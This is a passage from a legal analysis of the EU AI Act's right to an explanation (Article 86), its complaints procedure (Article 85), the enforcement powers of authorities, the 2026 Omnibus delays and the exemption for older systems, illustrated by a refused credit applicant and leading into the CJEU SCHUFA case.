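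This solution seems sensible for banking, where scoring is routine. It would help a job applicant at a small firm less, because she could not easily show that firms of that size normally use AI to sort applications.

### When the deployer refuses or stays silent

If a private deployer such as a bank does not answer, the applicant still has a right to an explanation and can sue for it in a civil court. Wendehorst and Dorffner find little else that would make the bank comply. Their analysis concerns Austrian procedure, but several of the problems stem from the Act itself.

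Article 99 of the Act, as it stood in 2025, sets specific maximum fines for breaches of listed provisions, and Article 86 is not among them. The list does include the duty to give notice, through Article 26, with fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. It therefore covers a bank that keeps its scoring system secret from applicants, but not one that discloses the system and then ignores their questions. The opinion argues that a breach of Article 86 still has consequences. Article 99(1) obliges member states to provide effective penalties for infringements of the Act in general, though it leaves them wide discretion over what these are.

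Compensation is also difficult to obtain. An applicant can claim damages only if she proves that the bank broke its duty, that she therefore failed to challenge the refusal properly or in time, and that the challenge would have succeeded. The last point is the hardest to prove, because the best evidence for it is likely to be the information the bank withheld. She must also show a financial loss. According to the opinion, however, the main harm in credit cases is likely to be non-material, such as the humiliation of being wrongly treated as a bad risk, and Austrian law does not generally guarantee compensation for that. The GDPR does, but the AI Act has no equivalent rule.

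She has a somewhat better chance if she sues over the refusal itself. She might be able to prove that the bank had scores assessed only by employees who had neither the permission nor the training to question them. According to the opinion, it is well arguable that the bank would then have to prove that a proper assessment would also have led to a refusal. An explanation of the system's role could supply some of her proof about the employees, which gives a careless bank another reason to keep the explanation vague.

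When a public authority makes the decision, the main problem is time. In Austria, the deadline for appealing against the loss of a benefit will usually have passed before separate proceedings over the explanation end, so the affected person may have to appeal without knowing the reasons or not appeal at all. It is also uncertain how she could enforce her right to an explanation, because an authority that ignores her request has not issued a formal decision she could contest.

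Applicants whom a bank has refused are the people most likely to need an explanation of a credit score, but they cannot use Austria's consumer conciliation bodies, which would be cheaper than going to court. Those bodies deal with disputes that arise from a contract, and a refused applicant has no contract with the bank.

### Proposed repairs

Most of the remedies that Wendehorst and Dorffner suggest are for the national legislature:

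- Compensation for non-material harm should be available on a broad basis. The opinion suggests that this might also satisfy the duty to provide an effective penalty.
- A public authority that withholds an explanation should have to issue a formal refusal, as under Austria's freedom of information law, so that the person has something to appeal against.
- People should be able to raise the missing explanation in their appeal against the decision itself. Alternatively, the law could let them appeal after the dispute about the explanation has ended.
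- Conciliation bodies should accept disputes about AI even if the parties never concluded a contract.
- An individual right of complaint, similar to the one in the GDPR, should cover breaches of Article 86.

The proposal on appeals looks the most valuable, because it deals with the loss of the remedy that the explanation was meant to support. But such rules would apply only in countries that adopt them.

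The European consumer organisation BEUC wants EU guidelines instead. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) recommends that deployers explain, without waiting for a request, every automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. A deployer that thinks it owes no explanation should have to justify its refusal within a short, fixed period. Consumers should then be able to take a suspected infringement to the market surveillance authority. BEUC therefore wants explanations to help consumers recognise breaches of the Act, such as ineffective oversight or biased data.

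If an explanation arrived with the decision, the applicant would not need to know about her right to ask for one, and the period for an appeal would not run out while she waited. But according to Wendehorst and Dorffner, commentators unanimously agree that Article 86 obliges the deployer to explain a decision only on request. Guidelines could therefore encourage deployers to explain without being asked, but probably could not compel them to. BEUC itself says that legislation should follow if guidelines prove insufficient. BEUC also wants applicants to receive information about biased data, which is hard to fit within the text of Article 86 because a bank that buys its software may know little about how the provider trained it.

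Consumer associations can already sue a company that systematically ignores requests for explanations, because the EU's Representative Actions Directive covers the AI Act. This suits a breach that affects thousands of people who would never go to court individually. In Austria, it is less clear whether an association can also obtain the explanations for the people concerned, but according to the opinion, it probably can.

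### Whether it adds much to the GDPR

In December 2023, six months after Parliament's vote, the Court of Justice held that Article 22 of the GDPR can apply to a credit score itself if a lender draws strongly on it. The person scored then has a right under the GDPR to meaningful information about the logic involved. This covered many of the cases for which Parliament had wanted a new right. AlgoSoc concludes, as do Wendehorst and Dorffner, that Article 86 lost much of its importance as a result. Under Article 86(3), the new right also gives way to other EU law, so it may seem to add little. AlgoSoc suggests that a person might find it easier to ask a national court for the system's logs and technical documentation.

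How much is left depends partly on Article 86(3). BEUC writes that Article 86 does not apply where the explanation under the GDPR does. Hospes and colleagues think that both rights can exist side by side, because Article 86 expressly requires an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the GDPR does not. The drafting history weakens their view, since Parliament's text said that the right applied independently of the GDPR and the negotiators replaced that sentence. But the final text sets Article 86 aside only "to the extent" that other law provides the same right, so the more natural reading is that the applicant can still ask for whatever the GDPR leaves out.

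Article 86 is more clearly useful when a human takes part in the decision. AlgoSoc gives the example of a public body whose algorithm selects people for a fraud investigation that officials then carry out. Article 22 of the GDPR will often not apply, because the officials do more than approve the algorithm's output. Article 86 can apply if the system counts as high-risk and its output influenced the decision enough. It can also cover decisions based on non-personal data, for example when an employer uses aggregated figures to assign shifts.

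If trained bank employees examine each score, the applicant gets a better check before the decision but may lose her rights under Article 22 of the GDPR after it. Article 86 can preserve her right to an explanation, but this depends largely on how courts interpret the word "mainly" in recital 171. If they interpret it strictly, the right will cover few decisions beyond those the GDPR already covers, and an applicant whose score was carefully reviewed could have no right to learn what the system contributed.

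## What happens to a complaint under Article 85

The refused loan applicant may learn from the bank's explanation that the employee assigned to oversee her score had no authority to depart from it. If so, the bank has probably breached Article 26(2), and she can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. But Article 85 does not guarantee that the authority will get her the loan she wants, or even tell her whether the bank broke the law.

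### Who can complain, and about what

Any person or organisation with grounds to consider that someone has infringed the Act may complain under Article 85, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu. The complainant does not have to be affected by the alleged infringement, so a bank employee, a journalist or a rival software company could file the same complaint as the applicant. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower rules to reports of infringements.

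However, a wrong decision is not in itself an infringement. If the credit register attributes someone else's debt to the applicant, the bank may have met all its duties under the Act and still have wrongly refused her. Her complaint must concern a breach of a duty, such as the duty to give notice that the bank uses a high-risk system, explain the decision on request, or assign competent overseers. She needs only grounds to suspect a breach, but most of what she knows will come from the bank.

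She also has to find the right authority. Marcelin (2026) notes in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a European Parliament research service briefing, that a separate authority may be in charge of checking high-risk systems at financial institutions. A complaint about a bank may therefore belong with the financial supervisor.

### What the authority owes the complainant

Under Article 85, the market surveillance authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work, in accordance with Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on checking products already on the market. It must handle the complaints under procedures it sets up for this purpose.

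Article 11(3) of the regulation (EUR-Lex, 2024) lists complaints as only one of the factors that authorities consider when they decide which products to check and how thoroughly, along with others such as possible hazards and the company's past record. Article 11(7) requires authorities to have procedures for following up on complaints, but does not specify what these must contain. An authority with few inspectors could therefore record the applicant's complaint, compare it with what it knows about the scoring software, and decide to look at other systems first.

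Neither Article 85 nor these provisions entitle her to an answer, a reasoned decision or a result within a fixed time. An authority may promise a reply in its own procedures, and national administrative law may require one, so what she can expect depends on the country.

The company under investigation has much stronger rights. Under Article 18 of the regulation, the authority must state the exact grounds for any measure and tell the company how, and by when, it can challenge the measure. Except in urgent cases, the company also gets at least ten working days to respond beforehand. These protections are reasonable for a business that may have to withdraw its product. But while the software company can contest an order to change its model, the applicant has no right under the Act to contest the authority's decision to do nothing.

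### What Parliament proposed in 2023

Data protection law gives complainants more rights. Under Article 77 of the GDPR, people can complain to the data protection authority about the processing of their own data, and the authority must inform them of the progress and outcome. Article 78 lets them challenge a legally binding decision that concerns them in court. They can also go to court if the authority does not handle the complaint or does not update them within three months.

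Parliament wanted a similar arrangement for AI. Its June 2023 amendments contained a right to complain (Article 68a) and a judicial remedy against the authority (Article 68b). According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary, people could complain, alone or in groups, if they considered that an AI system relating to them infringed the law. The authority would have had to inform them of the complaint's progress and outcome, according to Wendehorst and Dorffner. The law firm bpv Grigorescu's *New amendments to the proposal for a regulation on artificial intelligence* reports the same three-month limit as in the GDPR.

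| | GDPR, Articles 77 and 78 | Parliament's text, Articles 68a and 68b | AI Act, Article 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | People whose data is involved | People, alone or in groups, to whom the system relates | Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement |
| Information for the complainant | Progress and outcome | Progress and outcome | None required |
| Going to court if the authority is silent | Yes, after three months | Yes, after three months | No right under the Act |
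| Going to court over the authority's decision | Yes, if it is legally binding | Yes | No right for the complainant under the Act |

The court remedy, in Article 68b, was harder to agree on. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating note of 25 September, lists Articles 60 to 68e as ready for political confirmation, except for Articles 63a and 68b. The final Act has no equivalent of Article 68b and also drops the duty to inform the complainant. Wendehorst and Dorffner point out that the Act now provides a judicial remedy only for penalties, which helps the company that has to pay.

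Parliament also proposed a duty to investigate that the final Act left out. Under its amendments on EUR-Lex, an authority with sufficient reason to think a system violated the rights of vulnerable groups would have had to examine the system's design goals, input data, choice of model, implementation and outcomes. The final Article 79 requires only "particular attention" to systems that present a risk to such groups.

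The final text lets more people complain than Parliament's version would have. Parliament's version would have let the applicant insist on an answer about a system that scored her, but a bank employee who noticed a fault that affected only customers would have had no right to complain. Article 85 allows that employee to complain but does not oblige the authority to reply to either of them.

### A remedy or a tip-off

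Article 85 appears in a section of the Act headed "Remedies". Wendehorst and Dorffner consider that heading misleading because, in their view, the article's main purpose is to give the authority information. Other lawyers likewise describe it as a right to report an infringement, since the complainant need not be affected by it and the authority has no duty to act.

According to Recital 170, people harmed by AI systems already have effective remedies. This is compatible with the view that Article 85 is not an effective remedy, because it does not need to be one if other laws provide them. Whether the recital is correct varies by field. A refused loan applicant can request a review under consumer credit law and, in some cases, use rights under the GDPR. A person who wants an Austrian public authority to explain a decision may have no clear procedure for enforcing the right to an explanation.

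Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that because Article 85 presupposes effective protection elsewhere, member states may have a duty to create it where it is missing, at least for the right to an explanation. A recital alone would be a weak basis for such a duty. The argument is stronger when combined with Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees an effective remedy to anyone whose rights under EU law have been violated. Article 86 clearly gives the affected person a right of her own. It is harder to argue that she must have a remedy for the bank's poor oversight, because Articles 14 and 26(2) do not expressly give her a right.

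The text of Article 85 fits better with the view that a complaint is a tip-off. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page also presents individual complaints mainly as an "essential contribution" to enforcement. A complaint can still be useful, but an applicant who relies on Article 85 alone could miss the deadline for a remedy that might change the decision.

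### What the authority can order

An authority that takes up the complaint can require documents and data, inspect premises without notice, and obtain a product under a cover identity to take it apart. According to the Commission's page, market surveillance authorities can also access a provider's data sets and source code. They can therefore examine a scoring model far more closely than an applicant can, or even a bank that bought the software.

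The European Commission's *Article 79* page sets out the procedure for a system that presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights:

1. If the authority has sufficient reason to think that a system presents such a risk, it must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act.
2. If it finds that the system does not comply, it must require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it. The company has at most 15 working days, or less if other EU product law sets a shorter period.
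3. If the company does not do enough, the authority must take provisional measures of its own, such as restricting or prohibiting the system on the national market.
4. If neither the Commission nor another country's authority objects within three months of being notified, those measures count as justified.

The 15 days start only when the authority issues its order. Article 79 sets no deadline for the evaluation that comes first, which is likely to take much longer for a complex model. The evaluation step can still help a complainant, because the authority must carry it out once it has sufficient reason to suspect a risk. A well-documented complaint could supply that reason, although the authority judges whether it does.

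Regulation 2019/1020 also lets the authority set conditions for selling the product, require warnings, or have the product destroyed or made unusable. The authority can impose fines as well.

All these measures concern the system or a company's conduct, because the Act regulates AI systems largely as products. A loan refusal is a bank's decision about a customer, so even if the authority makes the provider stop treating parental leave as unemployment, the earlier refusal stands until the bank reopens the case or a court intervenes.

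An authority might try to go further and order the bank to re-examine every refusal the fault affected. The regulation leaves some room for this because its list of corrective actions is not exhaustive. But Article 79 refers to bringing the system into compliance, and the bank could reply that its past lending decisions are not part of the system. The power to alert "end users at risk" may not help either, since the end user of scoring software is probably the bank, and the people it refused might never learn that their scores were wrong.

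A data protection authority has more direct power over individual cases. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, it can order a company to correct personal data or to comply with a person's request to exercise her rights. A GDPR complaint is therefore the better choice for the applicant whose file contains a stranger's debt, although it does not oblige the bank to lend.

### How complaints can expose a systematic error

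Complaints under Article 85 may be more useful for faults that recur across many cases. For example, eleven people who applied to four different banks might complain in one year that they were refused credit after parental leave. Each bank would have received only a few of these applications and could treat them as unrelated. Even a diligent overseer at one bank would not see the pattern across all four. The authority can see that the banks all use software from the same provider, and can demand the training data and test results.

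A finding in one country can then have effects in others. For example, a complaint in Latvia could lead to a corrected score in Spain, because Article 79(4) requires the company to correct all the affected systems it has made available in the EU. Under Regulation 2019/1020, authorities in other countries can also use the evidence without further formalities, and must presume that the product is non-compliant unless their own investigation shows otherwise.

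The right to complain is not limited to people affected by the decision. This also helps here, because a consumer association can collect many cases and an employee of the provider may know about the fault from internal tests.

Complaints are a poor sample of errors because they rarely come from people who don't know that a system scored them or who were scored too favorably. An authority that chose its investigations mainly by the number of complaints would tend to overlook these errors, but it can also investigate on its own initiative. It also has to record which system each complaint concerns, because eleven complaints about the same system would not reveal much if they were filed under the names of four banks.

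### When the AI Office is responsible

Article 85 did not change in 2026. Complaints still go to the market surveillance authority, according to the text consolidated on 27 July and reproduced on Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* page. But that month the European Union amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which made the AI Office the only supervisor for two kinds of systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose AI model from the same company or corporate group, and the second is systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine. The first kind has exceptions, including certain systems provided by banks and other financial institutions.

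The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is the provider or belongs to the same group as the provider. For example, if a technology company builds a hiring tool on its own model and sells it to a supermarket chain, the AI Office supervises the technology company and a national authority supervises the chain. A rejected candidate who suspects both that the tool is biased and that the chain's staff were careless may have to complain to both.

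Under the new Article 75a(2), the AI Office may use its powers after an Article 85 complaint, even before it opens a formal investigation. The provision does not oblige it to act or to inform the complainant. However, the EU Charter entitles anyone who writes to an EU institution in a Treaty language to a reply, so the Office, as part of the Commission, must answer, though its answer could be very short.

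National authorities are entitled to a fuller response than complainants. If a national authority has good reason to suspect an infringement by a company under the AI Office's supervision, it can ask the Office to assess the matter. The Office must reply within four months, stating either that it intends to act or why it will not. If it acts, it must report major developments and the outcome. Parliament had wanted much the same guarantees for complainants. A complainant may therefore do best to persuade a national authority to make the request, although the law does not require that authority to pass on the Office's answer.

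The AI Office can end a case in several ways:

- Under Article 75b, it can accept commitments from the company, make them binding and close the case. It may reopen the case if the company breaks them, the facts change materially or the company supplied misleading information.
- Under Article 75c, it can find an infringement, order the company to comply and impose a fine. It can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of non-compliance.
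- It can close the case by a decision that there are no grounds for a finding of non-compliance.

Article 75d requires the Office to publish its decisions under Articles 75b and 75c, including the names of the parties and the main content. A complainant can therefore learn how a case ended even if nobody writes to her, and may be able to use the decision as evidence in court. Article 75d does not require the Office to publish anything about a complaint it never takes up.

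Article 75c also allows the Office to fine breaches of any applicable provision of the Act, including those not listed in Article 99(4), such as a failure to explain a decision under Article 86. If the technology company used the hiring tool to select its own staff and ignored a candidate's request for an explanation, the Office could fine it. The supermarket chain would face only whatever penalty national law provides for doing the same. The candidate receives none of the money in either case, and fines imposed by the Office go into the EU budget.

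### Equality bodies and other fundamental-rights authorities

An applicant who suspects that the bank penalised her for parental leave might do better to approach a body that deals with discrimination. Article 77 gives national authorities that protect fundamental rights access to information and documentation under the Act if they need it for their work. Since the 2026 amendments, they request this material from the market surveillance authority, which must, where necessary, obtain it from the provider or deployer "without undue delay". Both kinds of authority must also help each other. The fundamental rights authorities can still ask a company directly if another law gives them that power.

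This arrangement helps the applicant. In many countries, an equality body can advise or support a person who brings a discrimination claim, and it can now base that support on technical documents she could not get herself. But relying on Article 77 adds a step, because the equality body must wait for the market surveillance authority to respond. "Without undue delay" is not a fixed period, and an authority with few staff could cause delays.

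A market surveillance authority that identifies a risk to fundamental rights during an evaluation under Article 79 must in turn inform the relevant bodies and cooperate fully with them. A complaint about software could therefore reach people who know discrimination law, even if the complainant had never heard of them.

### Complaining to the deployer, or through an association

Only the bank can quickly reverse its own refusal and grant the loan. Article 27 requires public bodies, and deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness, to carry out a fundamental-rights assessment before first use. Under Article 27(1)(f), they must describe what they will do if a risk materialises, including their arrangements for internal governance and complaints.

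The Act does not specify how good these arrangements must be. It sets no time limit for a reply and does not require someone other than the original decision-maker to handle the complaint. Wendehorst and Dorffner also list Article 27 among the deployer duties for which the Act provides no specific fine. The rule probably adds little for the loan applicant, because consumer credit law already gives her a review. It could matter more to someone who has lost a benefit, if the agency sets up a fast complaints desk. That person could still miss the deadline for a formal appeal, because nothing in Article 27 suspends it.

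Consumer associations can also go to court under the Representative Actions Directive, and Wendehorst and Dorffner distinguish two kinds of action in Austrian law. An action for an injunction makes a company stop unlawful conduct, such as using standard terms that exclude the right to an explanation. According to Austrian case law on a related provision, such an action can also end an unlawful omission, so a court might order a bank to start answering requests. An action for redress can obtain compensation, repair, a price reduction or similar relief for the affected consumers.

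Unlike a complaint under Article 85, a collective action leads to a court ruling that binds the company towards the people it harmed. But the association bringing the action needs a legal claim, and a claim for compensation has to come from outside the AI Act. The Representative Actions Directive also protects only consumers in their dealings with businesses. It would cover people refused a loan, but not job applicants or people whose benefits a public agency has stopped, even though some of them are among those with the most to lose from a wrong decision.

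### Where to send a complaint in 2026

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities. In March 2026, Marcelin counted eight countries out of 27 on the Commission's list of single points of contact, the offices that the public and other authorities can approach. That spring, the list contained these entries:

| Country | Single point of contact |
|---|---|
| Cyprus | Commissioner of Communications |
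| Ireland | Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency |
| Latvia | Consumer Rights Protection Centre |
| Lithuania | Communications Regulatory Authority |
| Luxembourg | National Commission for Data Protection (awaiting final adoption) |
| Slovenia | Agency for Communication Networks and Services (awaiting final adoption) |
| Spain | AESIA, the AI supervisory agency (awaiting final adoption) |

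The Commission continuously updates its list of national contact points, so anyone who wants to complain in December 2026 should check it first. The contact point may not be the authority that investigates, because a country can divide the work by sector.

Article 85 sets no common form, language or method for filing a complaint and leaves the procedure to each authority. The authorities are also likely to differ in their experience with individual complaints. A consumer protection centre or a data protection commission deals with the public every day, whereas a cybersecurity agency may have to build a complaints service from scratch. Marcelin reports researchers' concern that the Act's largely decentralised enforcement could be uneven. The GDPR requires data protection authorities to cooperate in cross-border cases through a "one-stop shop", while the European AI Board, which brings together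 the member states under the AI Act, only advises and coordinates.

Complaints under Article 85 can hardly have produced a useful record of outcomes yet, because the article has applied only since August 2026 and the oversight and notice duties for Annex III systems do not start until December 2027. Until then, an authority that receives a loan applicant's complaint cannot find that the bank breached those duties when it scored her.

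## The period in which redress applies before oversight

Under the EU AI Act's original timetable, the articles on complaints and explanations and the human oversight duties for Annex III systems were all due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the oversight duties to 2 December 2027, so the articles on complaints and explanations apply 16 months before them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original date.

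### The amended timetable

Article 113 sets a general starting date of 2 August 2026, with exceptions. In the amended version, which Holistic AI's *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application* reproduces, the exceptions include Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. These sections contain the rules that classify systems as high-risk (Article 6), the design requirements (including Article 14) and the duties of providers and deployers (including Article 26). The general date applies to Articles 85 and 86 because they are in Chapter IX, on monitoring and enforcement, which is not among the exceptions.

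| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, most prohibited practices, AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Penalties and the rules on national authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Everything without a date of its own, including Articles 85 and 86 |
| 2 December 2027 | Classification, design requirements and operators' duties for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | The same rules for product-related systems under Annex I |

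The Omnibus also stopped most of the Act's rules from applying directly to AI in machinery. The Commission must write equivalent design requirements into machinery law, to apply by August 2028. Article 85, which gives people the right to complain, is not one of the few articles that still apply directly, so a worker who thinks a machine's AI lacks proper oversight functions would probably have to complain under machinery law.

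### Complaints that an authority can already act on

Article 85 covers complaints about any infringement of the Act, whether or not the system is high-risk. An authority can therefore already act on a complaint about a rule that applies today. Enforcement formally began on 2 August 2026 for the prohibited practices, AI literacy and the transparency rules in Article 50, among others, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026).

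For someone who has lost a benefit, the most useful of these is probably the ban on social scoring in Article 5(1)(c). Wendehorst and Dorffner cite an example from the Commission's guidelines, in which a welfare agency uses AI to estimate how likely recipients are to commit fraud. The agency relies partly on the nationality or ethnic origin of a recipient's spouse, whether the recipient has an internet connection, or behaviour on social networks. A recipient could complain about such a system now.

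The ban is unlikely to help the applicant whose bank refused her a car loan. The guidelines count payment behaviour as social behaviour, but the ban applies only if the score also leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to a disadvantage in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. A credit score based on her income and repayment history would not normally meet either condition, even if one entry were false.

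She might also have trouble finding an authority, because the list of national contact points in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) did not grow between the spring and the summer.

### Whether anyone can use Article 86 yet

Article 86 gives a right to an explanation only where the deployer used a high-risk system, and the Omnibus postponed the article that makes a system high-risk. No authority, court or scholar appears to have taken a public position on whether the right exists before December 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) comes closest. It says that the deferral is limited to Chapter III and leaves other obligations relevant to high-risk systems in place, but its only example is transparency duties. Both of the following readings are inferences from the text.

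On the first reading, the applicant can demand an explanation now. Article 113 does not postpone Article 86, and the legislature amended other articles in the same chapter without giving this one a later date. The term "high-risk AI system" also has meaning before Article 6 applies. The new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect bias, and according to Recital 9 it should apply early so that these providers can prepare for the later requirements. If a provider can already work out that its system is high-risk, a bank that receives a request can do the same.

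On the second reading, no system is legally high-risk yet, so nothing can trigger the right. The Future of Privacy Forum includes the classification rules among those that start in December 2027, and CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) defines high-risk AI as a system that falls under Article 6. Using Annex III alone to identify the systems would leave out the exemptions for minor uses in Article 6(3), which also start late. Article 86 would then cover more systems in 2026 than in 2028, which the legislature can hardly have wanted. To avoid this, a court would have to use the whole of Article 6 as a definition before the article applies as a rule.

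The deadline for guidance on Article 72 also supports the second reading. Article 72, which is in Chapter IX like Article 86, requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after launch. The Omnibus gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how to do this, which is 13 months after Article 72 formally began to apply but three months before the December date. The legislature therefore seems to have assumed that Chapter IX's duties on high-risk systems would in practice start at the same time as Chapter III, although it did not write this into Article 113.

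The first reading is closer to the wording of Article 113, but the second is probably closer to what the legislature intended. Wendehorst and Dorffner, writing before the Omnibus, agreed with other commentators that Article 86 would have fitted better near Article 26, with the deployer's other duties. If the drafters had put it there, the Omnibus would have postponed it as well. A national court could ask the Court of Justice to decide, but the answer might not arrive before December 2027.

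### Why few people would know to ask

Even if the first reading is right, the Omnibus has postponed deployers' duty under Article 26(11) to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system until December 2027. Until then, the Act does not require the bank to tell the applicant that a system scored her.

The transparency rules in Article 50 do little to fill this gap. They require providers to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot, but they do not generally cover a model that scores people in the background. *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026), an overview for the law firm DAC Beachcroft, says the Commission's guidelines do not even cover a customer service representative who uses AI assistance to answer someone. People exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation are better off. Article 50 already requires the deployer to inform them, and both uses are listed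 in Annex III, so they at least have a reason to ask for an explanation. Others must rely in the meantime on notices under other laws, such as the GDPR or the consumer credit rules.

An applicant who asks for an explanation may get a poor one. The Omnibus also postponed the provider's duty to supply instructions and the rules on automatic logs. A bank that bought its scoring software may therefore not know enough about the system to explain well what role it played in the decision.

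### Systems already on the market

For many systems, the oversight duties will not start in December 2027 either. Under the amended Article 111(2), if a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the relevant date, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. The article defines the date as "the date of application of Chapter III", but parts of that chapter apply from different dates. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) takes this to mean December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for product-related ones, a reading that fits the purpose of the rule.

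The exemption applies to a type and model of system rather than to each copy sold. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes this as a clarification of the grace period. Under recital 39, a provider that has lawfully placed at least one unit on the market in time can keep selling the same type and model without additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same.

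| System | When the oversight duties apply |
|---|---|
| Credit-scoring system first sold in 2025, same design | Not while the design stays the same |
| The same version, sold to a second bank in 2029 | Not while the design stays the same |
| The same system after a significant redesign in 2029 | From the redesign |
| System built for a benefits agency, in use since 2025, same design | By 2 August 2030 |
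| Credit-scoring system first sold in January 2028 | From the first sale |

The loan refused in 2028 therefore falls under Articles 14 and 26 only if the bank's scoring system is new or its design has changed significantly since December 2027. Recital 39 does not mention retraining, so a bank that only retrains its model each year on new repayment data cannot be sure whether it keeps the exemption.

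Providers and deployers of high-risk systems "intended to be used by public authorities" must take the necessary steps to comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. A person whose benefits are stopped by an agency should therefore have the Act's protection by then, while a bank's customer could still be dealing with an exempt system in 2035. It is less clear whether the deadline applies to a general hiring tool bought by a city council, because the provider may not have intended it specifically for public authorities.

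### Whether the exemption removes Article 86

Under Article 111(2), "this Regulation" applies to operators of older systems only after a significant redesign. The exemption is not limited to Chapter III. "Operators" includes deployers, and the paragraph expressly preserves only Article 5, on prohibited practices. Read literally, it frees a bank with an older scoring system from the duty to explain its decisions under Article 86.

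The literal reading matters today as well as after 2027. Every system that a deployer is using in December 2026 was on the market or in service before December 2027, so on that reading nobody can currently rely on Article 86, even if the dispute over Article 6 ends in the applicant's favour.

There are two arguments for a narrower exemption:

- **Its purpose.** Recital 39 describes the grace period as a way to give providers enough time and spare them new certification. A bank does not have to redesign its software to explain a refusal.
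- **Its side effects.** The literal reading would also free deployers of older high-risk systems from the AI literacy duty, which has applied since February 2025. SRD Rechtsanwälte describe the exemption more narrowly, as one from "the high-risk obligations", but do not discuss whether Article 86 is among them.

These are decent arguments, but the literal reading still seems stronger. A recital cannot override an article, and although that principle helps the applicant against the word "mainly" in recital 171, it works against her here. If the decision involved an older system, she would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone when the GDPR or consumer credit law also entitles her to an explanation.

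### The reasons for the delay, and the objections

In recital 40, the European Parliament and Council attribute the delay mainly to late standards and guidance, and to delays in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules. They say keeping the original date would have put the start of the rules at risk and could have raised costs significantly. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

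This is a good reason to give a provider more time to design a system that people can oversee, but a much weaker reason to postpone the duty to give notice. A bank does not need a technical standard to write "we used an AI system to assess your application". However, the legislature postponed whole sections, including the one that contains this duty.

Civil society groups objected to the whole delay. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with Amnesty International, Access Now and others, argues that the delay leaves affected people unprotected for longer in areas such as work, policing and public services. The groups would have preferred timely guidance and properly funded authorities. They also doubt that the delay gives companies legal certainty, since companies still have to prepare for the same rules.

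Their most specific objection concerns older systems. *AI Omnibus* (2026), by ECNL, one of the groups behind the joint paper, says providers are likely to rush non-compliant systems to market before December 2027. There is no evidence yet on whether they are doing so, but they have an incentive to, because one sale before that date can exempt later sales of the same version indefinitely. A provider keeps the exemption only if it leaves the design largely unchanged, which will be unattractive where products improve quickly. The exemption may matter more for a simple scoring model that a bank is happy to use for ten years.

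The exemption could also discourage providers from correcting systematic errors. Suppose a provider learns in 2029 that its older model treats parental leave as unemployment. If the correction counts as a significant change to the design, the provider must make the whole system comply with the Act, including Article 14. It might therefore leave the error in place. A bank could then refuse an applicant without the Act requiring a competent overseer or giving her a right under Article 86 to learn why.

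## Credit scoring: the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet cases

An applicant who is refused credit may have rights under the GDPR even if they cannot yet rely on the AI Act or their bank uses an older system that the Act exempts. The GDPR has applied since 2018 and makes no exception for old scoring systems. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has interpreted these rights in two cases about credit scores, one concerning SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, and the other concerning Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

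### Articles 22 and 15(1)(h)

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Despite the word "right", the CJEU treats this as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. Article 22(2) allows three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the company;
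- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. According to the CJEU, a national law that authorises automated decisions must guarantee the same rights. Human intervention normally comes after the decision, because Article 22 would not apply if someone had taken a real part in making it.

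Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask whether a company makes such decisions about them. If so, the company must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and likely consequences for them. Articles 13 and 14 oblige it to give the same information unasked. (Drivers for Uber and Ola have relied on the same rights against those platforms.)

### The SCHUFA case

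In July 2018 a woman identified in court papers as OQ applied for a loan of 5,000 euros from TeamBank's EasyCredit service. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, SCHUFA gave her 85.96% on a scorecard made for that product, which TeamBank described as "significantly increased to high risk". The bank refused the loan, although SCHUFA had no record of missed payments and she had met her mortgage commitments.

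She asked SCHUFA to explain the score and to delete data she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods but, citing trade secrecy, refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it had weighted them. It added that its business partners, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she took the commissioner to the Wiesbaden Administrative Court. That court asked the CJEU whether producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

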